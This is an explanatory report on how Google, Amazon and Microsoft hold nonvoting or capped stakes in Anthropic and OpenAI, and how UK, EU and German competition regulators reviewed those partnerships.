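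Amazon's other option is to waive the limit, and it has a strong reason to do so eventually because the notes mature. If cash repayment covers only principal and interest, Amazon would give up stock worth about $128 billion at the offering price for a small fraction of that. If it covers the full value of the shares, Anthropic would owe more than the roughly $117 billion it kept from the listing and the private sale. Cash repayment would hurt one company or the other, so most of these notes will probably become shares at some point if Anthropic's share price holds up.

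### What each kind of limit stops

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Who can lift it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership cap (Google, 14.99%) | Owning more than a set percentage of Anthropic | Lending more money; buying more shares as the total grows | Probably Google and Anthropic together, by changing their contract |
| Conversion limit (Amazon, 12%) | Turning notes into shares while the stake is too large | Keeping the notes; selling shares and converting more | Apparently Amazon, by waiver |
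| No votes (Class N stock) | Choosing directors and, generally, voting on a merger or sale | Owning any amount of the company's value | Anthropic's board and voting stockholders, by changing the charter; a sale to an outsider also turns the shares into voting stock |

Of the three barriers, the lack of votes is the hardest for an investor to remove while keeping its shares, because that would take a charter change approved by both the trust's majority on the board and the founders' majority of the vote. Google would need only Anthropic's agreement to raise its cap, and the two companies already do a lot of business together. Amazon's limit appears to depend on Amazon's own preference.

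If Google's and Amazon's shares were to gain ordinary votes, Google's cap would hold it to 14.99%, well below both the CMA's 25% mark for material influence and Delaware's one-third mark for a minority controller. Amazon would have 23.6% of the ordinary votes if all its notes converted, just below the CMA's mark, and 14.6% if no more of them converted. The founders' special share would roughly halve those figures while it lasted. A large conversion into voting stock could also require a US merger filing.

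## Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft owns a larger part of OpenAI than Google or Amazon owns of Anthropic, and its shares probably carry some votes. But Microsoft can't choose OpenAI's directors, because a nonprofit has kept that power under two different company structures. From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit managed the business through a company it owned. Since October 2025, it has held a special class of stock that lets it appoint the whole board.

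### A cap on profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research. Each investor in this capped-profit company could earn at most a set multiple of its investment, and any profit above that went to the nonprofit.

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July. In its decision on the partnership, the CMA redacted the amount Microsoft invested in March 2021 but gave a total of $13 billion for the first three investments. Subtracting the other two leaves about $2 billion for 2021.

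| Date | Microsoft's investment | Microsoft's rights on the nonprofit's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Could appoint a director |
| March 2021 | About $2 billion | Could appoint a director |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | None |
| December 2023 | | Could appoint a nonvoting observer |
| July 2024 | | None, after giving up the observer |
| October 2024 | A further amount, not public | None |

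These amounts seem to include money that Microsoft had promised but not yet paid. By March 31, 2026, it had paid $11.8 billion of a $13 billion commitment, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's quarterly filing.

Microsoft's cap multiple is not public either, so this example uses hypothetical figures. An investor puts in $1 billion, and its return is capped at 10 times that amount. If its stake earns $50 billion, the investor keeps $10 billion and the nonprofit receives the other $40 billion.

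A profit cap limits the money an investor can take out without limiting its votes. The investor in this example could hold 60% of the votes and choose every director despite the cap. Google's cap at Anthropic limits its percentage of the company rather than its profit.

A profit cap may not make control less attractive to a strategic investor. A purely financial investor that is close to its cap has little more to gain from running the company. But Microsoft also sold computing capacity to OpenAI and put OpenAI's models into its own products, and the cap applied only to the return on its investment. That business has since grown, and *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue from July to September 2026. That is almost as much as Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by the end of March.

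### Who managed the company

The contract among OpenAI's owners did far more than the profit cap to keep Microsoft from controlling the company. By 2023, the for-profit arm was a limited liability company, or LLC. The owners of an LLC can agree to leave its decisions to a manager instead of electing a board. OpenAI's manager was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, and this manager controlled OpenAI's strategy and daily operations.

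Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft could not appoint a director to the operating company, the entity that managed it or the nonprofit. It also had no membership rights in the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. An investor can take over an ordinary company by buying a majority of its shares, but no amount of investment in OpenAI's business could give an investor a vote on who ran the nonprofit.

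Microsoft and the other investors voted only on matters related to what the CMA calls typical financial investor protections. The exact list is not public. Such protections usually let investors refuse changes that would damage their stake, such as a new class of investment with first claim on the profits. They let an investor block a decision, but not set the company's direction.

A veto can still give an investor a lot of bargaining power. In late 2024, OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company to raise more money. It told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over this restructuring to increase its influence elsewhere. The CMA redacted the name of the right but classed it as a financial investor protection. It also thought the way Microsoft may have used the right was consistent with a high degree of influence. Microsoft could therefore have affected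 OpenAI's legal form, and through it OpenAI's ability to raise money, even though it had no directors on OpenAI's board.

### The board seat Microsoft never used

The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used this right, which was its only claim to a board seat. The 2023 agreement did not include the right, though Microsoft invested $10 billion under that agreement, by far its largest sum.

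The nonprofit's board had six members in early November 2023, so one director could not have controlled the nonprofit. But that director would have had a vote on the chief executive and on every other board decision. Microsoft's investment alone never gave it such a vote.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, without consulting Microsoft. In December, Microsoft gained the right to appoint a nonvoting observer to the board, which it gave up in July 2024. Google's terms at Anthropic did not include a board observer.

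By then, a single seat would also have given Microsoft less influence, because the nonprofit's board had grown from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025. Altman was the only OpenAI executive among the ten. An additional director from Microsoft would have had one of five votes on the 2023 board and one of eleven on the 2025 board.

### From capped profits to ordinary stock

The capped-profit structure ended on October 28, 2025, when the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at that point:

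| Owner | Stake in OpenAI Group PBC |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% |
| OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit | 26% |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% |

Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. In its announcement of the new agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI calls the 27% an "as-converted diluted" figure, meaning that it also counts shares that investors and employees could receive later. Microsoft would have had 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, so sales of stock to other investors had already reduced its percentage by about a sixth.

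All of OpenAI's owners now hold the same type of ordinary stock, whose value rises and falls with the company's, so Microsoft's profit is no longer capped. On paper, Microsoft's stake was already worth about 10 times the $13 billion it had committed.

The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps in exchange for its 26% stake and a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had campaigned against the original plan, notes that the nonprofit's earlier stake was reportedly about 2%. The group could not judge whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI had not published the details of the caps or the warrant.

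Microsoft also gave up some power over OpenAI's finances. According to Fortune (2025), the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on how OpenAI could raise capital. Microsoft gained an uncapped return and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but did not get a seat on the new company's board.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

OpenAI Group PBC's Class N stock shares its name with Anthropic's nonvoting stock but has almost the opposite purpose. The OpenAI Foundation holds the OpenAI stock and uses it to appoint every director of OpenAI Group PBC. The closest equivalent at Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's single share, which generally lets the Trust elect only a majority of the board.

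The Foundation's sole power to appoint directors was a condition of the restructuring, as Delaware News (2025) reports. The Foundation can also remove them. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds that, while the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to:

- sell the company or its material assets;
- change the public benefit in its charter, or its corporate governance guidelines;
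- issue more Class N stock;
- create stock that can vote for directors, or give existing stock that vote;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The rule on voting stock is the main barrier to Microsoft's control of OpenAI. Microsoft could not gain the right to vote its shares for directors unless the Foundation agreed, even if OpenAI's management and all the other stockholders were in favor.

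The Foundation could give up this protection, since its own board decides whether to keep the Class N stock. The Foundation must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. This notice would give the state time to go to court, but the requirement does not give the state a veto.

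An exception also applies to Class B stock that OpenAI issues when it buys another company. The exception suggests that Class B stock carries some kind of vote for directors, which is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's sole power to appoint them. It may exist for tax reasons, since US law sometimes lets the owners of a company sell it without an immediate tax bill if the buyer pays with its own voting stock. In any case, the exception would help the owners of a business that OpenAI acquires, not an investor who pays cash for shares.

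The Foundation's board appoints OpenAI Group's directors, who are mostly the same people. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI promised that one of the other seven would leave the company's board within a year.

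Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors put the company ahead of the mission, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". It also notes that the Foundation's power would in that case mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The structure would therefore still work as a barrier to Microsoft.

### What Microsoft's shares can vote on

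Microsoft can't vote its shares to elect directors, but it can probably vote them to remove directors. Not For Private Gain reads OpenAI Group's charter as letting stockholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than one-third of the board in any 12 months.

If every share has one vote and the October 2025 percentages are a fair guide to voting power, Microsoft is in an unusual position:

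- Removal takes about 66.7% of the votes. If the Foundation opposes it, the other stockholders have 74% among them.
- Without Microsoft, they have only 47%, so they cannot remove a director against the Foundation's wishes.
- With Microsoft's 27%, they need another 39.7%, which is about 84% of all the remaining shares.

Such a removal therefore requires Microsoft's support, though that support is far from sufficient. It would remain necessary until Microsoft and the Foundation together owned less than a third of the company.

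Winning the vote would gain Microsoft and its allies little. They could remove at most one-third of the board, or two of its seven directors, and the Foundation would appoint the replacements. The threat of removal might still make some directors more cautious.

Microsoft can probably also vote on a merger, unless OpenAI's charter takes that vote away. Its 27% stake is too small to approve or block a merger alone, but if Microsoft opposed one, supporters would need more than two-thirds of the other shares. This gives Microsoft a modest ability to obstruct a rival's purchase of OpenAI, which Google and Amazon generally lack at Anthropic. The Foundation can block such a sale alone.

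Microsoft's 27% stake is also below Delaware's one-third threshold for a minority controller. Like Google and Amazon at Anthropic, Microsoft owns enough stock to sue if the directors neglect their balancing duty. But a suit would not help it on safety and security issues, where OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

Neither the California agreement nor OpenAI's description of its structure includes a cap on Microsoft's stake, a limit on its further purchases or a Microsoft veto. The companies' private contracts could still contain such terms. There is reason for caution because the CMA withheld from its published decision the most useful investor protection Microsoft had before the restructuring.

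Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake under the equity method, recording its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, which Amazon does not do for its Anthropic stake. According to om.co, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $5.9 billion on OpenAI in the nine months to March 31, 2026, compared with a $2.7 billion loss in the same period a year earlier.

Most of the gain arose because the restructuring reduced Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI. Under the equity method, an investor can record a gain when its percentage falls if new investors pay enough for their shares that its smaller portion of the company's net assets is worth more. The gain is a poor measure of the market value of Microsoft's stake, which was many times larger.

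### After the 2026 funding rounds

Microsoft reported a stake of about 27% at the end of March 2026, the same as in October 2025, so the figure probably does not count all of the stock that OpenAI agreed to sell in early 2026. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

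Microsoft's percentage falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares to others. If new investors bought $100 billion of stock at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new investment, and Microsoft bought none, a 27% stake would shrink to about 24%, worth about $200 billion. Microsoft would remain a very large owner, and the Foundation would appoint the directors either way.

The two companies amended their agreement again in April 2026, making Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology nonexclusive. The amendment did not change how OpenAI chooses its board.

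OpenAI has other strategic investors. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, took part in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024, along with the Japanese investment company SoftBank. In February 2026, Amazon and Nvidia each agreed to invest tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. Amazon therefore has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Microsoft does through its Anthropic shares.

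Oracle, by contrast, agreed to help fund Stargate, a separate company that builds data centers for OpenAI. A stake in Stargate does not give Oracle any ownership of OpenAI.

These investors face the same barrier as Microsoft. OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to sell them shares that carry votes for directors, except under the narrow exception for acquisitions. Several of them could vote with Microsoft to remove a director, but they could not choose the replacement.

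### The three stakes compared

A single nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses OpenAI's directors, so OpenAI's structure depends less than Anthropic's on keeping votes away from a particular investor. An outsider who bought Microsoft's OpenAI shares would gain no votes for directors, while one who bought Amazon's Anthropic shares would gain votes for some of Anthropic's directors. The reliability of OpenAI's barrier therefore depends on the Foundation's board.

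| | Microsoft in OpenAI | Google in Anthropic | Amazon in Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of stake | About 27% in March 2026, probably less after later share sales | 13.4% at the November 2026 listing | 14.6% at the listing; 23.6% if all its notes convert |
| Money invested | $13 billion committed, $11.8 billion paid by March 2026 | About $33 billion | About $18 billion |
| Votes for directors | None | None | None |
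| Other votes | Probably on removing directors and on mergers | Only where Delaware law requires a class vote | Only where Delaware law requires a class vote |
| Board rights | None now; a director right until 2023 and an observer right in 2023–24, both given up | No seat | No seat |
| Cap | No public ownership cap; a profit cap until October 2025 | 14.99% ownership cap | 12% limit on converting notes, which Amazon can apparently waive |
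| Who elects the directors | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects four of seven; founders and Class A holders elect three | Same as for Google |

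## What UK and European regulators decided

Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't elect any directors at the labs they partly own, but UK merger law also covers influence that an investor has without votes. The CMA examined all three partnerships between December 2023 and March 2025. It found each time, for different reasons, that it had no power to review the deal, so it never decided whether any of the partnerships harms competition.

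### The UK test

Companies don't have to report mergers in the UK, as the law firm BCLP explains in its briefing *New year, new UK merger control thresholds*. The CMA therefore has a team that looks for deals worth investigating, and this team picked out all three partnerships.

Before the CMA can rule on a deal's effect on competition, it has to establish that there is a relevant merger situation. In 2024, that meant three conditions:

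1. Two enterprises have ceased to be distinct. This happens when one gains at least material influence over the other, or moves up to a higher level of control.
2. The deal is large enough. Either the target has UK turnover of more than £70 million, or the deal gives the two companies a combined share of at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service.
3. The case is in time. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation. The period starts when the deal completes or when the material facts come out, whichever is later.

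A deal must meet all of these conditions to fall within the CMA's merger powers, so the CMA can stop as soon as it finds one the deal doesn't meet.

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of decision | September 27, 2024 | November 19, 2024 | March 5, 2025 |
| Had they ceased to be distinct? | Undecided | No, because Google had no material influence | No, because Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control |
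| Was the deal large enough? | No | Turnover too low; share of supply undecided | Undecided |
| Was the case in time? | Undecided | Undecided | Too late for the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 |

### Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) covers the first $4 billion that Amazon lent Anthropic, through notes convertible only into nonvoting stock. Under nonexclusive arrangements, Anthropic had also made Amazon its primary cloud provider and agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips and offer its models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models in the cloud.

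Amazon also had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them. Nothing in the published text obliges Anthropic to follow the advice, but the CMA redacted another of Anthropic's commitments and at least one further right, as well as the examples of significant business issues.

The CMA thought that rights like these could contribute to material influence, and so could the cloud and distribution contracts. In an earlier case about Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral, it had applied its usual test of dependence on a supplier to contracts for computing capacity.

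The CMA did not apply this reasoning to Amazon because the deal was too small. Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was no more than £70 million. The CMA also tried various descriptions of what the two companies sold, using data from them and others, but found none that gave them a combined share of supply of at least 25%.

Amazon had consistently told the CMA that it did not have material influence over Anthropic. The CMA neither accepted nor rejected this, so its decision is not evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

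### Google and Anthropic

Less than two months later, the CMA this time decided the question of influence, finding in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was still too low, but a combined share of 25% was more plausible because Google and Anthropic had two of the world's leading model families, Gemini and Claude. The CMA left open whether they met the 25% share.

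Google had no votes in Anthropic and no right to a board seat, and its notes could convert only into nonvoting shares. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also asked about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, since its trustees elect Anthropic directors. Anthropic answered that, to its knowledge, no trustee had ever worked for Google.

Like Amazon, Google had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. This right came from a side letter, a private agreement that supplements the main investment contracts. Google and Anthropic first signed the letter in October 2022 and signed the latest version in August 2024.

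The CMA thought these rights alone were unlikely to give Google material influence, for two reasons. Other investors had the same or similar rights and might want Anthropic to follow a different strategy, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in practice.

The argument about other investors is the weaker of the two. It works when investors disagree, as Google and Amazon might over whose chips Anthropic should use. But both companies sell cloud computing and would probably prefer that Anthropic rent capacity rather than build its own data centers. Two investors with consultation rights could reinforce each other on a question like that.

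An investor can also have influence because other shareholders and managers trust its judgment. Google knows a lot about AI, but so does Amazon, and the CMA considered most of Anthropic's other shareholders sophisticated or technically expert. Internal documents did not suggest that anyone at Anthropic gave Google's opinion special weight.

Anthropic seemed to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one company. In 2023, it got computing capacity from both Amazon and Google, with Amazon as the primary provider. It sold its models directly and through both companies, and it continued to raise money from a range of investors. None of its contracts with Google required it to get Google's consent for any course of action.

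The CMA noted that a supplier can have material influence even without an exclusive contract, so it also read Google's and Anthropic's internal documents. The two companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, such as how to carry out the cloud and distribution agreements.

These documents are probably the best evidence in the case because they record how the companies behaved rather than what their contracts allowed. But the legal test is whether Google *could* materially influence Anthropic, not whether it had. The finding also applies to the partnership as it stood in November 2024, before Google had invested most of its money.

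### The side letter and the time limit

The side letter may also have kept the Google case within the four-month time limit. The CMA sent Google its first enquiry letter only in June 2024, well over four months after the press had reported Google's investments and its cloud deal with Anthropic in 2023.

The CMA had learned of the side letter on April 18, 2024, during its Amazon investigation. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA argued that the letter's August 2024 version restarted the four-month period because the companies had not made it public. A private agreement could therefore keep a partnership open to review long after its main terms are public.

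Weil objects that the letter does not seem to have been material to the outcome. This seems a bit unfair to the CMA, because the letter was the source of the consultation rights, the main formal channel of influence the CMA had to assess. A fact can be material to a review even if it doesn't change the result. The CMA did not rule on the time limit in its decision, so that point remains unsettled.

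### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI on December 8, 2023, because of what had happened at OpenAI the month before.

At the start of November, three of the nonprofit's six directors were OpenAI executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent.

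On November 17, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did.

On the evening of November 19, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab at the company. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On the morning of November 21, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

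That evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it. These changes took effect on November 29.

It could look as if Microsoft had overruled OpenAI's board and then had it replaced. After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Its main findings were:

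- The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft.
- Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors afterward, and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI.
- Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's own executives and staff organized the petition and also put pressure on the board.
- Microsoft gave its views on the new board only indirectly, through Altman, and its role in choosing the members was not decisive.

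The CMA blacked out the text that immediately follows the last of these findings, so outsiders can't check how it reached that conclusion.

Microsoft had no votes, so it could not stop OpenAI's board from dismissing Altman. It still helped reverse the decision by offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. The offer was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing capacity and had a license to its technology. Nonvoting stock and ownership caps do not prevent an investor from applying this kind of pressure.

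The CMA might have had a stronger case if most of OpenAI's staff had actually moved to Microsoft. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection, another AI developer. The CMA decided that this transfer of people and know-how, together with a license, could count as a merger, but cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor. Weil notes that this was the only one of the CMA's five AI partnership cases where it found it had jurisdiction.

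### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA started from the position that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since its first investment in July 2019. It then had to decide whether Microsoft had later gained de facto control, which would require more than a veto over some of OpenAI's plans.

OpenAI's account of the relationship changed during the investigation. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024, it made a submission about Microsoft's position on five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The later account also deserves some caution, because OpenAI was planning its restructuring and had an interest in looser terms with Microsoft.

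#### Governance and money

Despite having few formal rights, Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior management, according to the companies' documents. The CMA also found that Microsoft had on some occasions used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, but it redacted the details.

Microsoft's financial influence over OpenAI had weakened by the time of the decision. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI had raised more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and it had also arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks.

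#### Computing capacity

For years, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The CMA concluded that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's conduct, the details of which the CMA blacked out, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

In January 2025, about six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms. It kept a right of first refusal over new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could go elsewhere if Microsoft could not supply enough. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training, which made the Stargate data-center project possible. But Microsoft remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

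The CMA found that Microsoft could still use computing capacity to exert a high degree of influence after these changes, but it gave the changes particular weight in deciding that Microsoft did not have de facto control. *Open and shut?*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that some changes in the partnership may have been a response to the investigation. If so, the CMA helped reduce Microsoft's influence over OpenAI even though it had no power to order the changes.

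#### Intellectual property

Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could also use it commercially. The license did not cover some technology, including anything related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

The CMA gave three examples of commercial plans that Microsoft's interests may have affected. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the other company seems to have built its own product with OpenAI's API. Around the same time, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have accepted a direct deal between Apple and OpenAI. In late 2024, OpenAI dropped a plan that the CMA did not identify.

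There was also evidence that OpenAI acted independently of Microsoft. Microsoft pointed out that ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023, directly targeted Microsoft's business customers. In 2024, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to both Google Drive and Microsoft's competing storage service. The CMA noted that OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding other investors and other sources of computing capacity.

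The CMA found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. This seems reasonable on the published evidence. Microsoft could make some of OpenAI's plans difficult or perhaps impossible, but OpenAI chose which models to build and competed with Microsoft for customers.

### Too late to review the 2019 investment

Material influence over a company is enough for a UK merger review, and Microsoft acknowledged having it over OpenAI. The CMA still could not review the partnership, because Microsoft had gained that influence in 2019 and the time limit for a review had expired.

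The CMA had already decided twice not to investigate the partnership. In 2019, it did not think an investigation was worthwhile because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On February 1, 2023, after the $10 billion investment, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA did not investigate because it thought that Microsoft had probably had material influence since July 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

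By late 2023, the CMA could have had a case against Microsoft only if the company had moved up to de facto control of OpenAI. Acknowledging its influence therefore did Microsoft little harm and probably helped, because it placed the only clear change of control too far in the past for the CMA to act on. But Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was recent, so Amazon had good reason to deny having any material influence.

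The UK's four-month limit protects companies from reviews of old deals, but it is a weakness in an industry that changes as fast as AI. An investor can gain influence over an AI lab while the lab is too small to interest the regulator, and keep that influence as the lab becomes one of the most valuable companies in the world.

The CMA said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had worried that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and software makers, and that the partnership might affect competition to supply the specialized computing capacity AI needs. It did not examine whether either had happened because it had no jurisdiction.

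### The charge of political pressure

The BBC reported that Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group, called the CMA "defanged" after the Microsoft decision and pointed to the British government's call for regulators to help economic growth. The Law Society Gazette's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* (2025) repeats the quotation.

The timing of the Microsoft decision invites suspicion. In February 2025, the CMA proposed major changes to its merger reviews to give businesses more certainty, and it announced the decision in March. Macfarlanes thinks the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious full review when the government was so focused on growth and investment.

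The CMA collected evidence for almost 15 months before it opened its formal inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The inquiry was a formality that started on March 4, 2025 and ended on March 5, according to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

The CMA said its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took so long because the relationship was complex, the companies kept changing their terms, and the law draws no sharp line between material influence and de facto control. It based its decision on the partnership as it stood in early 2025, when OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft.

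Political pressure is hard to rule out, because the CMA had a lot of discretion over where to draw that line. A bolder authority might have decided the case in 2024, before the cloud terms loosened, and perhaps found de facto control. But the problem with the 2019 investment was unrelated to the politics of 2025, and the European Commission had already reached a similar conclusion about control.

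The law firm Weil, by contrast, considers the CMA too interventionist, because the regulator put companies in four of the five AI cases through investigations of 2 to 15 months before concluding that it could not review their deals.

### The European Commission and Germany

In January 2024, the European Commission (2024) announced that it was gathering information about competition in generative AI. It was also checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules. Those rules apply only to deals that give lasting control, so material influence is not enough.

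In a June 2024 speech republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the Commission had concluded after a thorough review that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She repeated the conclusion that September in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (Vestager, 2024) and said the Commission would continue to monitor the relationship.

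The free-expression organization ARTICLE 19 had argued the opposite. Its *EU submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership* claimed that OpenAI's leadership struggle of November 2023 and other developments "strongly suggest" that Microsoft had decisive influence, the EU's standard for control. The CMA's later account of those events supports the Commission's view more than ARTICLE 19's, though the CMA applied UK law and withheld some of its evidence.

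In the June speech, Vestager announced further questions about whether exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI could harm competitors. The Commission could pursue these questions without showing that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because antitrust rules cover harmful agreements between independent companies.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided its case before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023), published two days before the dismissal, dates the decision to September 2023.

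German merger law, like the UK's, covers influence short of control. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, Microsoft had gained "material competitive influence" over OpenAI by 2019, or by 2021 at the latest. But companies must notify the authority of such a deal only if the target also has substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. By then Microsoft already had its influence, and the authority did not think the latest agreements had increased it.

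Regulators in the UK and Germany both accepted that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but neither could review it. Microsoft had gained that influence before OpenAI did much business in either country. Germany's regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, said it would look again if Microsoft's influence increased.

### Would Anthropic qualify now?

The UK has changed its size thresholds since the two Anthropic decisions. The new thresholds apply to deals completed after January 1, 2025. The table below combines the accounts in BCLP's briefing and Blake Morgan's *UK competition law reforms explained*.

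| Test | In 2024 | Since January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turnover | Target has more than £70 million in the UK | Target has more than £100 million in the UK |
| Share of supply | Combined share of at least 25% | Combined share of at least 25%, and one company has UK turnover of more than £10 million |
| Hybrid | Did not exist | One company has a UK share of at least 33% and UK turnover of more than £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK |

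The hybrid test matters most for large technology companies. Sidley (2025), another law firm, notes that the two companies don't have to sell the same thing. Google has well over a third of UK internet searches, and its UK turnover is far above £350 million. According to Mills & Reeve, the other company can satisfy its part of the test by being incorporated in the UK or carrying on activities there. Anthropic sells Claude in the UK, so a new deal between Google and Anthropic would almost certainly meet the test.

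Amazon would probably qualify too, through cloud computing or another of its large UK businesses. Anthropic may also pass the turnover test on its own by now. It was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, and a company that size very likely sells more than £100 million a year in the UK.

The CMA could therefore no longer dismiss a case on size alone, as it did in the Amazon case. It would have to decide whether a new deal gave Amazon or Google material influence over Anthropic, or raised their influence to a higher level. The CMA could review Google's purchase of stock at Anthropic's November 2026 listing until about March 2027. But that purchase added only 0.9% of the company in nonvoting stock, so it would be a weak case on its own. The CMA would have a stronger case if it could show that the much larger cloud commitments of 2026 had made Anthropic dependent on Amazon or Google.

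Amazon might then have the same defense as Microsoft. If the CMA found that Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, Amazon could reply that it had gained this influence in 2023 or 2024 and that the time limit had passed. This would be awkward because Amazon told the CMA in 2024 that it had no such influence. But the CMA never ruled on that question, so no earlier finding would prevent Amazon from making the argument.

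The test for material influence may also become narrower. In early 2026, the government consulted on replacing the CMA's open-ended assessment with a closed list of factors. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* lists a holding of at least 15% of the shares or votes as one proposed factor. Google's 14.99% cap would keep it just below that level. Amazon's 14.6% is also below it, but would rise to 23.6% if Amazon converted all of its notes. Whether Amazon then met the threshold would depend on whether nonvoting shares count.

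The government also wants to limit how the CMA measures shares of supply. JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA’s Competition Regime* explains that the CMA could use only established measures such as value, quantity and capacity, rather than any criterion it chose. In its response to the consultation, the CMA supported "the vast majority" of the package.

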